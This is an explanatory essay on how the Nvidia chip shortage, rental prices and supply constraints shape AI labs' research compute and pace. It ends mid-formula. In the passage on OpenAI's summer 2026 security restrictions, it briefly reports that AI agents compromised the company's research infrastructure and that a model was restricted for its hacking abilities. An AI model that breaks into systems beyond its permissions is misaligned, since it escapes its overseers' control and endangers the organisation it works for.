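# How the Shortage of High-End Nvidia Chips Affects AI Research Teams and the Pace of Model Development

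## The chips, the shortage and how research teams use computing

Developers train and run modern AI models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic these models need. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones. For much of the time since early 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware, buyers have wanted more of Nvidia's best chips than they could get. The shortage directly affects research teams because their experiments usually involve training a model, which they cannot do without chips.

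Researchers disagree about how the shortage affects the pace of their work. Some think the supply of chips sets the speed of progress. Others argue that scarcity pushes teams toward methods that need less computing, which rivals then copy, or that good people and good ideas can make up for much of the missing hardware. These arguments all depend on how much computing a piece of research takes and what that computing costs.

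### What an accelerator does

Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from the hardware that draws video games. The chips that come up repeatedly in discussions of the shortage are the H100, its successor the H200, and the newer B200 and B300 of the Blackwell generation. GB300 systems combine B300s with Nvidia's own central processors.

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and running it means multiplying tables of those numbers by tables that represent the input. An ordinary processor performs a few such multiplications at a time, while an accelerator performs many thousands. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. People in the field use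 "compute" to mean both the work and the capacity to do it.

The chip can sustain that speed only if its memory supplies data fast enough. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor and reads them at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At these speeds, the chip must perform about 295 operations on every byte it reads, or part of it sits idle. Training reaches that ratio fairly easily, since the chip loads a parameter once and applies it to a large batch of data. Generating text for one user takes only one operation per byte, because a language model produces one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and for each token the chip must read every two-byte parameter to do two operations with it. Operators close the gap by serving hundreds of users together, but each conversation needs its own memory.

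Rental prices show the value of memory size and speed. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read 4.8 trillion bytes from it per second. On 28 November 2026, an H200 rented for $6.88 an hour, more than double the $2.95 for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Some of that difference may come from the age of the machines and their rental terms.

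Large training runs need thousands of chips because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. The modest run worked out below would take one H100 nine years. A model of 100 billion parameters also needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, to store the parameters and the running records that the training procedure keeps about each one. That makes 1.6 trillion bytes, enough to fill twenty H100s before any data is loaded. Teams therefore split the model and the data across many chips. The chips must exchange results after each step before starting the next, so a slow connection leaves all of them waiting. Within a server, Nvidia's own links carry up to 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100. Connections between servers are many times slower, and good ones are expensive. A team can train one large model on five thousand GPUs joined by a fast network, but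 would find it difficult if the same GPUs were scattered over several sites.

### From operations to GPU-hours and dollars

Owners rent chips out by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Converting a training run into GPU-hours takes one more quantity, utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job really uses. Waiting for memory and for other chips keeps it well below 100 percent, and 35 percent is a reasonable figure for a competent team on a large run. Then:

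GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

A training run of 10^23 FLOP can train a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on about 2.4 trillion tokens of text, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. An H100 at 35 percent utilisation does 3.46 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.25 × 10^18 an hour, so the run takes about 80,000 GPU-hours. A thousand H100s would finish it in a little over three days, while a university group with one eight-GPU server would need almost fourteen months.

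The price depends heavily on the date. Tunguz (2026) reports in *The AI Bullwhip* that on-demand rents for an H100 passed $9 an hour in the rush of early 2023. The run costs about $720,000 at that rate, compared with about $237,000 at the 28 November 2026 rate of $2.95.

The saving disappears on the newest chips. A B200 does about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the same number format, so it would need 35,000 GPU-hours at equal utilisation. At the hourly price of $9.52 that EconoTimes gives for the same day, that would cost about $336,000. B200 renters also pay for larger and faster memory, quicker links and support for more compact number formats, which this calculation leaves out. A team with a small experiment may do better on older hardware.

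Utilisation matters as much as price. The run takes 112,000 GPU-hours at 25 percent utilisation and 56,000 at 50 percent, so engineers who double utilisation in effect double the team's chips. GPU-hours also rise in proportion to the total FLOP. A run a thousand times larger, at 10^26 FLOP, takes 80 million GPU-hours, which would occupy 50,000 H100s for 67 days.

### Four uses for the same chips

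That last figure describes a final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Developers first run experiments, including small-scale trial runs, tests of a new method against an old one, and the training of whole models that are never released. The other two uses are forms of inference, which means running a finished model. Most inference serves customers, but a growing share serves the lab's own researchers, who use models to write code, produce training data and grade other models' answers. Measurements of computing use don't distinguish this research from customer traffic.

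Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who cofounded the research group Epoch AI, suggested dividing the total into compute for research and development and compute for serving users. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, he cited reports that about 60 percent went to research and development. The compute needed for serving can grow very fast. Heim pointed out that if ten times as many people use a model ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute. If those users pay a flat monthly subscription, the provider's income does not rise to match.

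Customer demand also peaks while people are awake, whereas training runs day and night. When demand is low, a lab can use the spare chips for experiments that can be interrupted, but it still needs enough chips to meet peak demand or it has to turn customers away.

In spring 2026 several labs made these trades in public. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's model Claude reported exhausting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak times. OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while its coding assistant Codex reached four million developers a week. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describing "very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing for lack of compute.

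In one case from early December, research took priority over serving users. Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, was looking to rent GB300s. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that Musk wanted to use them to answer Grok users' requests, so that training could use all the capacity in the Colossus 2 data centre that SpaceX had not rented out. Musk would consider only chips that were already installed and powered.

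### How the shortage arose

The first shortage, in 2023, was of the GPUs themselves, and it eased. By early 2026 a B200, a much faster chip than the H100, rented for $2.75 an hour, less than a third of what an H100 had rented for at the height of the shortage. Prices then rose again, and Tunguz put the B200 at $4.08 around April, up 48 percent in two months. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, had raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

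By this time the tightest points in the supply chain were elsewhere. Tunguz describes a shortage that began with GPUs in 2023, moved to memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, then to ordinary processors and hard disks, and finally to data centre buildings, which cost $20 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Tunguz attributes this to the bullwhip effect, a long-known supply chain pattern in which a rise in final demand causes much larger swings among suppliers further back, because each firm along the way adjusts its orders late and by too much.

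Memory was the worst of these in 2026. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. New memory lines need clean rooms, which take years to build. Scientific American's interview with Heim describes the few companies able to run such factories as fully booked. In August, *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026) reported that Nvidia was passing soaring memory costs on to buyers of its servers.

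A manufacturer has to join the finished processor and memory on a common base with thousands of very fine connections. Few factories can do this step, called advanced packaging, so a shortage of packaging capacity delays accelerators even when there are enough processors and memory stacks. TSMC, which does much of the chipmaking and packaging, announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand its capacity.

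Suppliers still have reasons to be cautious about expanding production. According to Heim, a chip factory that runs much below 80 percent of capacity can ruin its owner, and makers of gas turbines, whose market had been flat for a decade, were just as wary when data centre builders asked for several times their usual output. Turbines matter because electricity supply had also become a limit. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses in the autumn of 2026 for lack of electricity. Nvidia's sales include such chips, but researchers cannot use them until they have power.

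In late August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts implied growth "doubling next year", but that the company expected about 70 percent because supply was limited. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, interprets "doubling" as a doubling of revenue. Analysts expected sales of about $411 billion in the current financial year. Sales would reach $822 billion the next year if they doubled, but nearly $700 billion if they grew by 70 percent, leaving more than $100 billion of demand unmet. Memory was the largest constraint Nvidia named. Its resellers told Martin that waits were as long as a year, although one vendor that had bought stock in advance could ship some models in about two weeks.

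However, a forecast does not commit a customer to buy, and a customer who expects rationing has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Supply also grew quickly throughout the shortage, though buyers wanted still more. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. The bank JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips from all makers would rise by more than half, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, and then to 23.3 million in 2027.

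### Rental prices and the easing of late 2026

Rents react within days, so they are the best running measure of how tight the market is. They are also easy to misread, because each index measures something different. One takes completed deals and another advertised prices, and contracts range from an hour to several years. Two indices for the same chip, the B200, run as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Ornn index, dollars per GPU-hour | SemiAnalysis index, dollars per GPU-hour |
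|---|---|---|
| Early September | 6.38 | 5.52 |
| 8 November (Ornn's peak) | about 9.95 | no figure |
| About 23 November | 9.07 | no figure |
| Early December | 8.92 | 6.62 |

The September and December figures come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a report by the news site TechCrunch. The November figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese financial news agency's report, with the peak calculated from the 8.8 percent fall it reports. Over the same three months, the rent of a B200 rose by 40 percent on Ornn's index, which tracks completed deals, and by 20 percent on the index of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. By December the two indexes differed by more than two dollars. A percentage change in "GPU prices" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the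 index, the chip and the date.

Reports in the second half of November showed rental prices falling. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips on a large scale, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Small customers now paid roughly what Anthropic and Google already did, without the premium that scarcity had added. Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, roughly 23 percent below the going rate. The B300 had fallen 24 percent on Ornn's index since mid-October.

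Two articles in The Information pointed the same way. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. This is what one would expect if buyers had over-ordered during the shortage, and it is a reason to discount the customer forecasts that Nvidia quoted in August.

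The firms that compile the indices drew a milder conclusion. According to Сизов's retelling of a TechCrunch report, Ornn's head of markets said the drop in on-demand rents was a one-off that followed new American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The head of research at Silicon Data, another index firm, saw no sign of weaker demand. The chief executive of a small cloud company guessed that the rules might return a gigawatt of capacity to the market, a large amount but too little to cause a serious glut. All three earn their living from this market, but prices support their view, since a B200 still cost far more in early December than in September.

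According to SemiAnalysis, as summarised by 凤凰网, the market for rentals of less than three years barely functioned for most of 2026 because large labs and cloud companies, which could borrow easily, had locked almost all new chips into contracts of up to five years. The few short deals that took place were at distorted prices. In November, new supply was on the way: more than 600 megawatts from a programme that Nvidia runs with smaller cloud companies, new SpaceX data centres, and some 300 megawatts that overseas customers had to give up under the new rules. As a result, contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent that month, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. By then, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

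Musk objected that a single average hides two markets. Musk said rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks, and had fallen mostly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without demanding network needs. Musk has a stake in this market, both selling this capacity and looking for more of it. Still, the claim fits the technical demands of training, and if it is right, lower rents reached teams that run experiments before they reached anyone assembling a cluster for a frontier model.

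GPU rents also don't track the price of using AI. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Parekh reports that from late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48 percent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. Research teams that pay to use someone else's model therefore faced very different price changes from teams that rent GPUs to train their own.

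### Whether Nvidia added to the scarcity

In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an account of Nvidia's year that led some commentators to ask how real the shortage had been. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims*, the company pushed for more financing deals with its own customers in the middle and later part of the year to keep GPU prices high while it had too many wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) on order from TSMC. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, warned finance staff that the largest cloud companies intended to turn to chips from elsewhere, and that Nvidia had by then committed to buying more wafers and memory than it could use.

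Nvidia provided financing by joining 129 venture investments in a year, compared with 49 in 2023, and by guaranteeing $36 billion of obligations connected with cloud computing. Such a guarantee lets a young company sign a lease that a landlord or bank would otherwise refuse, and then fill the building with Nvidia's chips. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, presents the link between this financing and "artificial scarcity" as speculation, and relates it to a claim by the critic Ed Zitron that about half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses.

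Nvidia says demand outran what its suppliers could make. Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts in August that everyone in the supply chain was "running flat out" and that Nvidia needed much more supply. Chief financial officer Colette Kress called tight memory supply "a symptom of the same demand surge" that drove the company's growth.

The August statements are hard to reconcile with a surplus of wafers and memory that same summer. They could both be true if the surplus was brief, or if the scarce parts were of a different kind from the plentiful ones, but Nvidia has not published the figures that would settle the question. In any case, the Journal describes a company stimulating demand, which is different from withholding supply, and the sales record suggests that Nvidia was not withholding it. Its revenue rose 20 percent from one quarter to the next, and its commitments to buy from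 suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which draws on the company's filing. A firm trying to restrict supply would be unlikely to increase both. Idle chips in warehouses are also weak evidence of withholding, since some of them are waiting for electricity.

The criticism of Nvidia that still stands is about its prices. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, so it could easily have charged less when large customers began to look elsewhere. According to the Journal, it chose to finance new customers instead. From August it cut back on that financing too, pausing some deals and reducing its commitment to an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. In October Huang told the heads of smaller cloud companies to collect payment from their customers in advance,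 and added, "You're not charging what you should be charging."

### Short of chips or short of money

A researcher who says "we cannot get GPUs" may mean that no supplier will deliver at the going price, or only after a long wait. The researcher may also mean that chips are available but the team cannot afford them. An academic group with $50,000 has this second problem. At the H100 rate of late November, it can buy about 17,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of what the 10^23 FLOP run needs, and more factories in Taiwan would help it only by lowering the price. The business customers of one Nvidia reseller have the money and want the machines on their own premises, but the reseller tells them to wait eight to twelve months.

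Many startups fall between the two, because in 2026 the terms of a contract often mattered more than the hourly rate. Suppose a young lab wants 1,000 GPUs for three months of experiments at $10 an hour. That would cost about $22 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. If the only contract on offer runs for five years, the lab must commit to paying $438 million, and its access to chips depends on whether a lender believes it will still exist in 2031. The lab's problem is a lack of credit, although to the lab it looks the same as a shortage of hardware.

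High prices turn the first kind of shortage into the second. Heim expects providers to raise prices eventually, though in spring 2026 they preferred to ration use so that every customer got something. Once prices rise, teams that can pay get chips at once, and the rest are held back by their budgets instead of a queue. Nvidia's guarantees also affected who could pay, because they gave some young companies the credit to bid for scarce hardware and so raised the price for every team without such a backer.

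## The view that chip supply sets the pace of research

Even labs with plenty of money ration GPUs among their researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called this job "pain and suffering", as Goldman reports in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (2026). Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Goldman that his team complained most about its GPU limits, and that finding more compute had become one of his main jobs. When he asked Huang for more GPUs, the answer could be that they were already sold.

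Some people conclude that chip supply sets the pace of research. They reason that a lab has more ideas than it can test and learns which ones work only by running them on chips, so a lab with more chips learns faster. Brockman went further in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, suggesting that the lab with the most compute will win if the leading labs' models keep improving quickly and roughly in step.

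OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has blamed a lack of compute for dropped projects. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), she described "a vertical wall of demand" for the company's products. Brockman said in a video that this demand made it hard to launch features and invest in research. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026, that developing and training its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). It rents much of this compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and warned investors that these companies, which have their own AI products, could serve their own needs first.

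All these speakers benefit if others believe them. OpenAI needs investors to pay for data centres, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treats Brockman's video as partly a justification of that spending. Friar was answering reports of missed targets. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, but they also use it to list every risk they can think of. Nvidia benefits when chips seem scarce, but Catanzaro's account is still the hardest to discount because Nvidia turned down its own researchers to supply paying customers.

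Inside a lab, managers divide the chips, and a team's share can change quickly. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. It received far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. At Nvidia, Catanzaro's work on the Nemotron models won more support once colleagues saw it as important to the company's future. A shortage therefore affects teams in the same lab unequally, and probably hurts most the teams whose work has no obvious link to the next product.

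### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher thinks that a change to a network's design will make training cheaper. The researcher first trains a small model with the change and a matching one without it, then compares them. Some changes help small models but not large ones, so the team repeats the comparison at larger scales and drops the ideas that stop working. It also tests the remaining ideas together, because two changes that each help may interfere with one another. Before committing months of chip time, the team rehearses the final training run at a reduced size, which developers call a derisking run.

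OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of the company's own work. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it and build the software to test it at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, then add the ideas that worked to a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

Researchers can design and write without many chips, but they need chips for every comparison, and the result determines what they try next. A delayed run therefore delays the decisions that depend on it. With fewer chips, a team can test fewer ideas, run smaller tests, or accept a later release.

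### A month of experiments on 1,000 H100s

A team with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. At 35 percent utilisation, they provide about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for about 900 tests of 10^21 FLOP each or nine tests of 10^23 FLOP each. The larger tests are the size of the 7-billion-parameter training run described earlier.

One small test takes about 800 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on a server with eight GPUs. With 1,000 GPUs, the team can run 125 of these tests at once. A single 10^23-FLOP test uses all 1,000 GPUs for more than three days, during which nobody else on the team can run anything.

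A sensible team would mix the sizes. It could try 300 ideas at 10^21 FLOP, take the best 30 to 10^22, and take the best three of those to 10^23. Each stage would use a third of the month's compute. (A comparison needs a run without the change as well, but many ideas can share the same one.)

With half the chips and the same three test sizes, the team can try 150 ideas, promote 15, and run only one or two large tests. It can still try all 300 if it makes every test half as big, but its largest test is then further in size from the model it hopes to build. If it keeps both the number and the size of the tests, the month's programme takes two months.

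A team that loses half its chips may lose less than half its discoveries. If its researchers can tell which ideas are weak, they will drop those first, and 150 well-chosen tests may find almost as much as 300. If they cannot tell, they should expect to lose about half of their discoveries. How much chips limit research therefore depends partly on how well researchers can choose between untested ideas.

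The number of tests also depends on utilisation, which is lower for experiments than for long final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. At 15 percent utilisation, the full 1,000 GPUs would complete only about 385 small tests a month, fewer than 500 GPUs would complete at 35 percent.

Chip supply also limits rehearsals. A rehearsal that uses a tenth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP final run needs 10^25 FLOP, which would take this team 11 months. The 50,000 H100s that could complete the final run in 67 days would finish the rehearsal in a week.

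### How much goes to experiments and how much to final runs

The available estimates suggest that labs use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. If final runs used most of it, a shortage would mainly make released models smaller. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts because they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

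| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data and basic research. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research compute from the accounts and estimated the cost of final runs themselves. They matched each spending period with models released about three months later and estimated the FLOP used to train each model. They then converted the FLOP to GPU-hours with the formula given earlier and multiplied the hours by a rental price.

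The conversion has a wide margin of error. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for most training, with lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. They drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to estimate the range of possible results. MiniMax's total depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That probably understates the true figure, because the calculation excludes the cost of training Hailuo but still includes the cost of the research behind it.

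OpenAI's figure is based instead on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024. The reports put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. If it had assumed three, the share of final runs would have fallen from 9.6 to about 8 percent.

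The cost of GPT-4.5, one of the main models of that period, is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that its training used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With the same range of prices, the training cost is $130 million if every value is at its low end and $1.2 billion if every value is at its high end. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

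The exact percentages are unreliable, but the finding that final training runs take a minority of the money is fairly safe. Their share of the computation is probably larger, because they use the chips more efficiently. The finding also doesn't show that the other 80 or 90 percent of the money went to testing new ideas. The make-up of that spending remains unclear, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI systems might speed up AI research.

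Labs also spend more on research compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The estimate is based on late-2025 projections reported by The Information. Among Chinese companies, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much, according to their published accounts.

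### Customers and research

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

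These figures give little support to the complaint that customers take chips away from research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135 percent from about $1 billion a year earlier. As a share of the compute bill, that cost fell from 44 percent to 27 percent, even though Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold. The rest of the compute bill grew about fivefold. The comparison is rough, since the cost of serving customers may include items other than computing and may leave out people who use Claude free of charge.

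Both accounts can be true over different lengths of time. In any week, a lab has a fixed number of chips, and a chip being used to serve customers can't be used for experiments. Brockman described this conflict, and it explains why Anthropic tightened its usage limits in the spring of 2026. Over a year or more, revenue from customers pays for additional chips. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini, so it could afford both to serve its customers and to expand research.

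A lab can use customer revenue to buy more computing for research only when a supplier can deliver it. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future computing and infrastructure, and some of that capacity will not start until 2031. If demand jumps before the new chips arrive, the lab has to limit computing for either its customers or its researchers.

### The lab's own AI agents

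AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software, now also use research chips. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by coding-agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges outside customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. By Tunguz's reading of the company's charts, the median was $14 in late March. In total, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, up from less than one before June.

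In early September, $600 would rent four B200s for about a day, or roughly 100 GPU-hours. A test of 10^21 FLOP takes about 350 hours on one B200 at 35 percent utilisation, so a researcher who uses $7,000 of inference a day could rent enough GPU time for about three such tests with the same money. The inference costs OpenAI less than $7,000, because its prices include a profit. Epoch AI thought a margin of around 50 percent was plausible for 2024. If that still holds, the inference costs OpenAI as much as one or two tests a day.

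Spending on agents across a whole organisation was still modest in August. In a lab of 1,000 researchers with the same pattern of use as OpenAI's, the heaviest 100 users would account for at least $700,000 a day and the next 400 for at least $240,000, for a total close to $1 million or somewhat more. OpenAI's research compute cost nearly $14 million a day in 2024, and its compute has grown a great deal since. After a few more months of growth like that between March and August, agents would compete seriously with experiments for compute. Outsiders have no good way to follow this, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

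Agents also increase the demand for experiments, because a researcher can start more runs when agents write the code and fix failed jobs. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It also says its available compute has grown since 2025, so agents may not be the only cause.

OpenAI's present claim is milder than Brockman's. It calls compute "another gating factor" alongside the research tasks that agents cannot yet do, but it expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point. If better AI models and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, smarter agents will produce more ideas than the lab can test, and progress will depend increasingly on chips. People who expect labour to replace missing compute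 dispute that the two are strong complements.

### Whether a large bill shows a bottleneck

The billions that labs spend on research compute do not prove that chips hold them back. An airline may spend more on fuel than on pilots and still cancel flights because it has too few pilots. The binding constraint is the input where an extra dollar would raise output most. To identify it, one has to compare what another million dollars of chips would add to research with what another million dollars of salaries would add.

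A lab that can buy as much of everything as it likes will keep moving money toward whichever input does more good per dollar. Once it has finished, an extra dollar achieves the same everywhere and no input is binding, however uneven the bills. The bills then show how much weight each input has. Cunningham and colleagues use this idea to measure the growth of research effort:

growth of research effort = sum over all inputs of (share of research spending × growth of that input)

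Anthropic's 2025 figures put compute at 59 percent or more of research spending, because the $2.9 billion for staff and other expenses includes people who do no research. At that share, a 10 percent increase in research compute alone would raise research effort by about 6 percent. If the shares stayed the same, halving the compute would cut effort by about a third. The loss would be larger if compute and staff were strong complements. Discoveries may grow more slowly than research effort.

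This calculation assumes that a lab can move its money to where it does the most good, but a lab that has to wait a year for chips cannot do so. An additional chip would be worth more to the lab than its price, so the spending share understates how much compute matters. The best evidence of a bottleneck is therefore an unmet request from a buyer willing to pay the going price. Catanzaro's refused requests come close to this, as do the long waits that Nvidia's resellers reported.

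Some evidence points the other way. In November Anthropic gave up its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which a lab desperate for any chip would be unlikely to do. But it may have been moving to better hardware, since between May and October it had agreed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia GPUs through 2029. Anthropic can also run its work on Amazon's, Google's and AMD's chips, using software that by its own account took "years of significant investment". A lab with that choice can be less short of compute than of Nvidia's chips. Smaller teams that have written their code only for Nvidia's hardware can't switch in this way.

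OpenAI's security restrictions in the summer of 2026 were close to a test of this view. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The company had the chips during the pause, but safety rules set the pace of that work.

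On 7 August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall. It follows that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

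OpenAI put the chips to other uses within days, as one would expect at a lab with a long queue of experiments. This shows that its researchers could use more compute than they had. But OpenAI had already secured the chips, and researchers will use an idle GPU for experiments that would not be worth renting one for. A better measure of whether chips were the binding constraint would be how much the researchers learned from the replacement experiments, which OpenAI has not published.

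## The view that scarcity makes research teams more efficient

A team that can't get more chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. At Nvidia, Bryan Catanzaro's team builds Nemotron, a family of models that anyone may download and modify and that are known for needing few GPUs. Catanzaro told Goldman that limits on his own teams' GPUs drove the push to make the models efficient. "In a supply-constrained world, efficiency is also intelligence," he said. With a fixed number of chips, a model that needs half the computing per answer can work on each problem for twice as long.

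Others make the same argument about whole companies and countries. A commentary from the American think tank Brookings, prompted by the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that "scarcity fosters innovation." The Internet Governance Project (2025) cites a researcher who has worked in AI labs in both the United States and China. By this account, American labs have plenty of GPUs and put scale first, while Chinese labs have reorganised their work around getting the most from each chip.

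Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, argues that the shortage helps by forcing companies to choose between projects. His example is OpenAI's closure of Sora. He compares the bottleneck to a shortage of capital, which rewards only the best companies. The comparison is weak for 2026, when long rental contracts favoured firms with good credit, whether or not they had good ideas. His evidence also covers only companies dropping projects, not finding ways to do them with less compute.

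### Induced innovation

Economists call the general idea induced innovation. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become expensive (quoted in Acemoglu, 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*).

History supports the claim that scarcity changes what researchers aim at. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) studied the British cotton industry during the American Civil War. In 1860 the southern states supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton. The war cut that supply, and mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and hard to clean. Patents for the three types of machine that dealt with those defects surged relative to patents for all other spinning machinery. Hanlon estimates that waste from Indian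 cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent between 1862 and 1868. Inventors had made an inferior substitute usable, much as an engineer might do with a second-best chip. Meanwhile, the industry's output fell by as much as half.

The claim that scarcity brings more invention is harder to defend. When labour is scarce, firms have more reason to invent machines that replace workers, but they also have fewer workers to use any new machine and less profit to pay for it. Acemoglu showed that labour scarcity speeds up technical advance if better technology lowers the value of one more worker, and slows it down if better technology raises that value.

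The same reasoning works with chips in place of workers. Let C be a team's physical compute and A its algorithmic efficiency, which rises when the team needs less compute for the same result. Their product is called effective compute.

value of the team's work = F(A × C)

value of one more unit of compute = A × F′(A × C)

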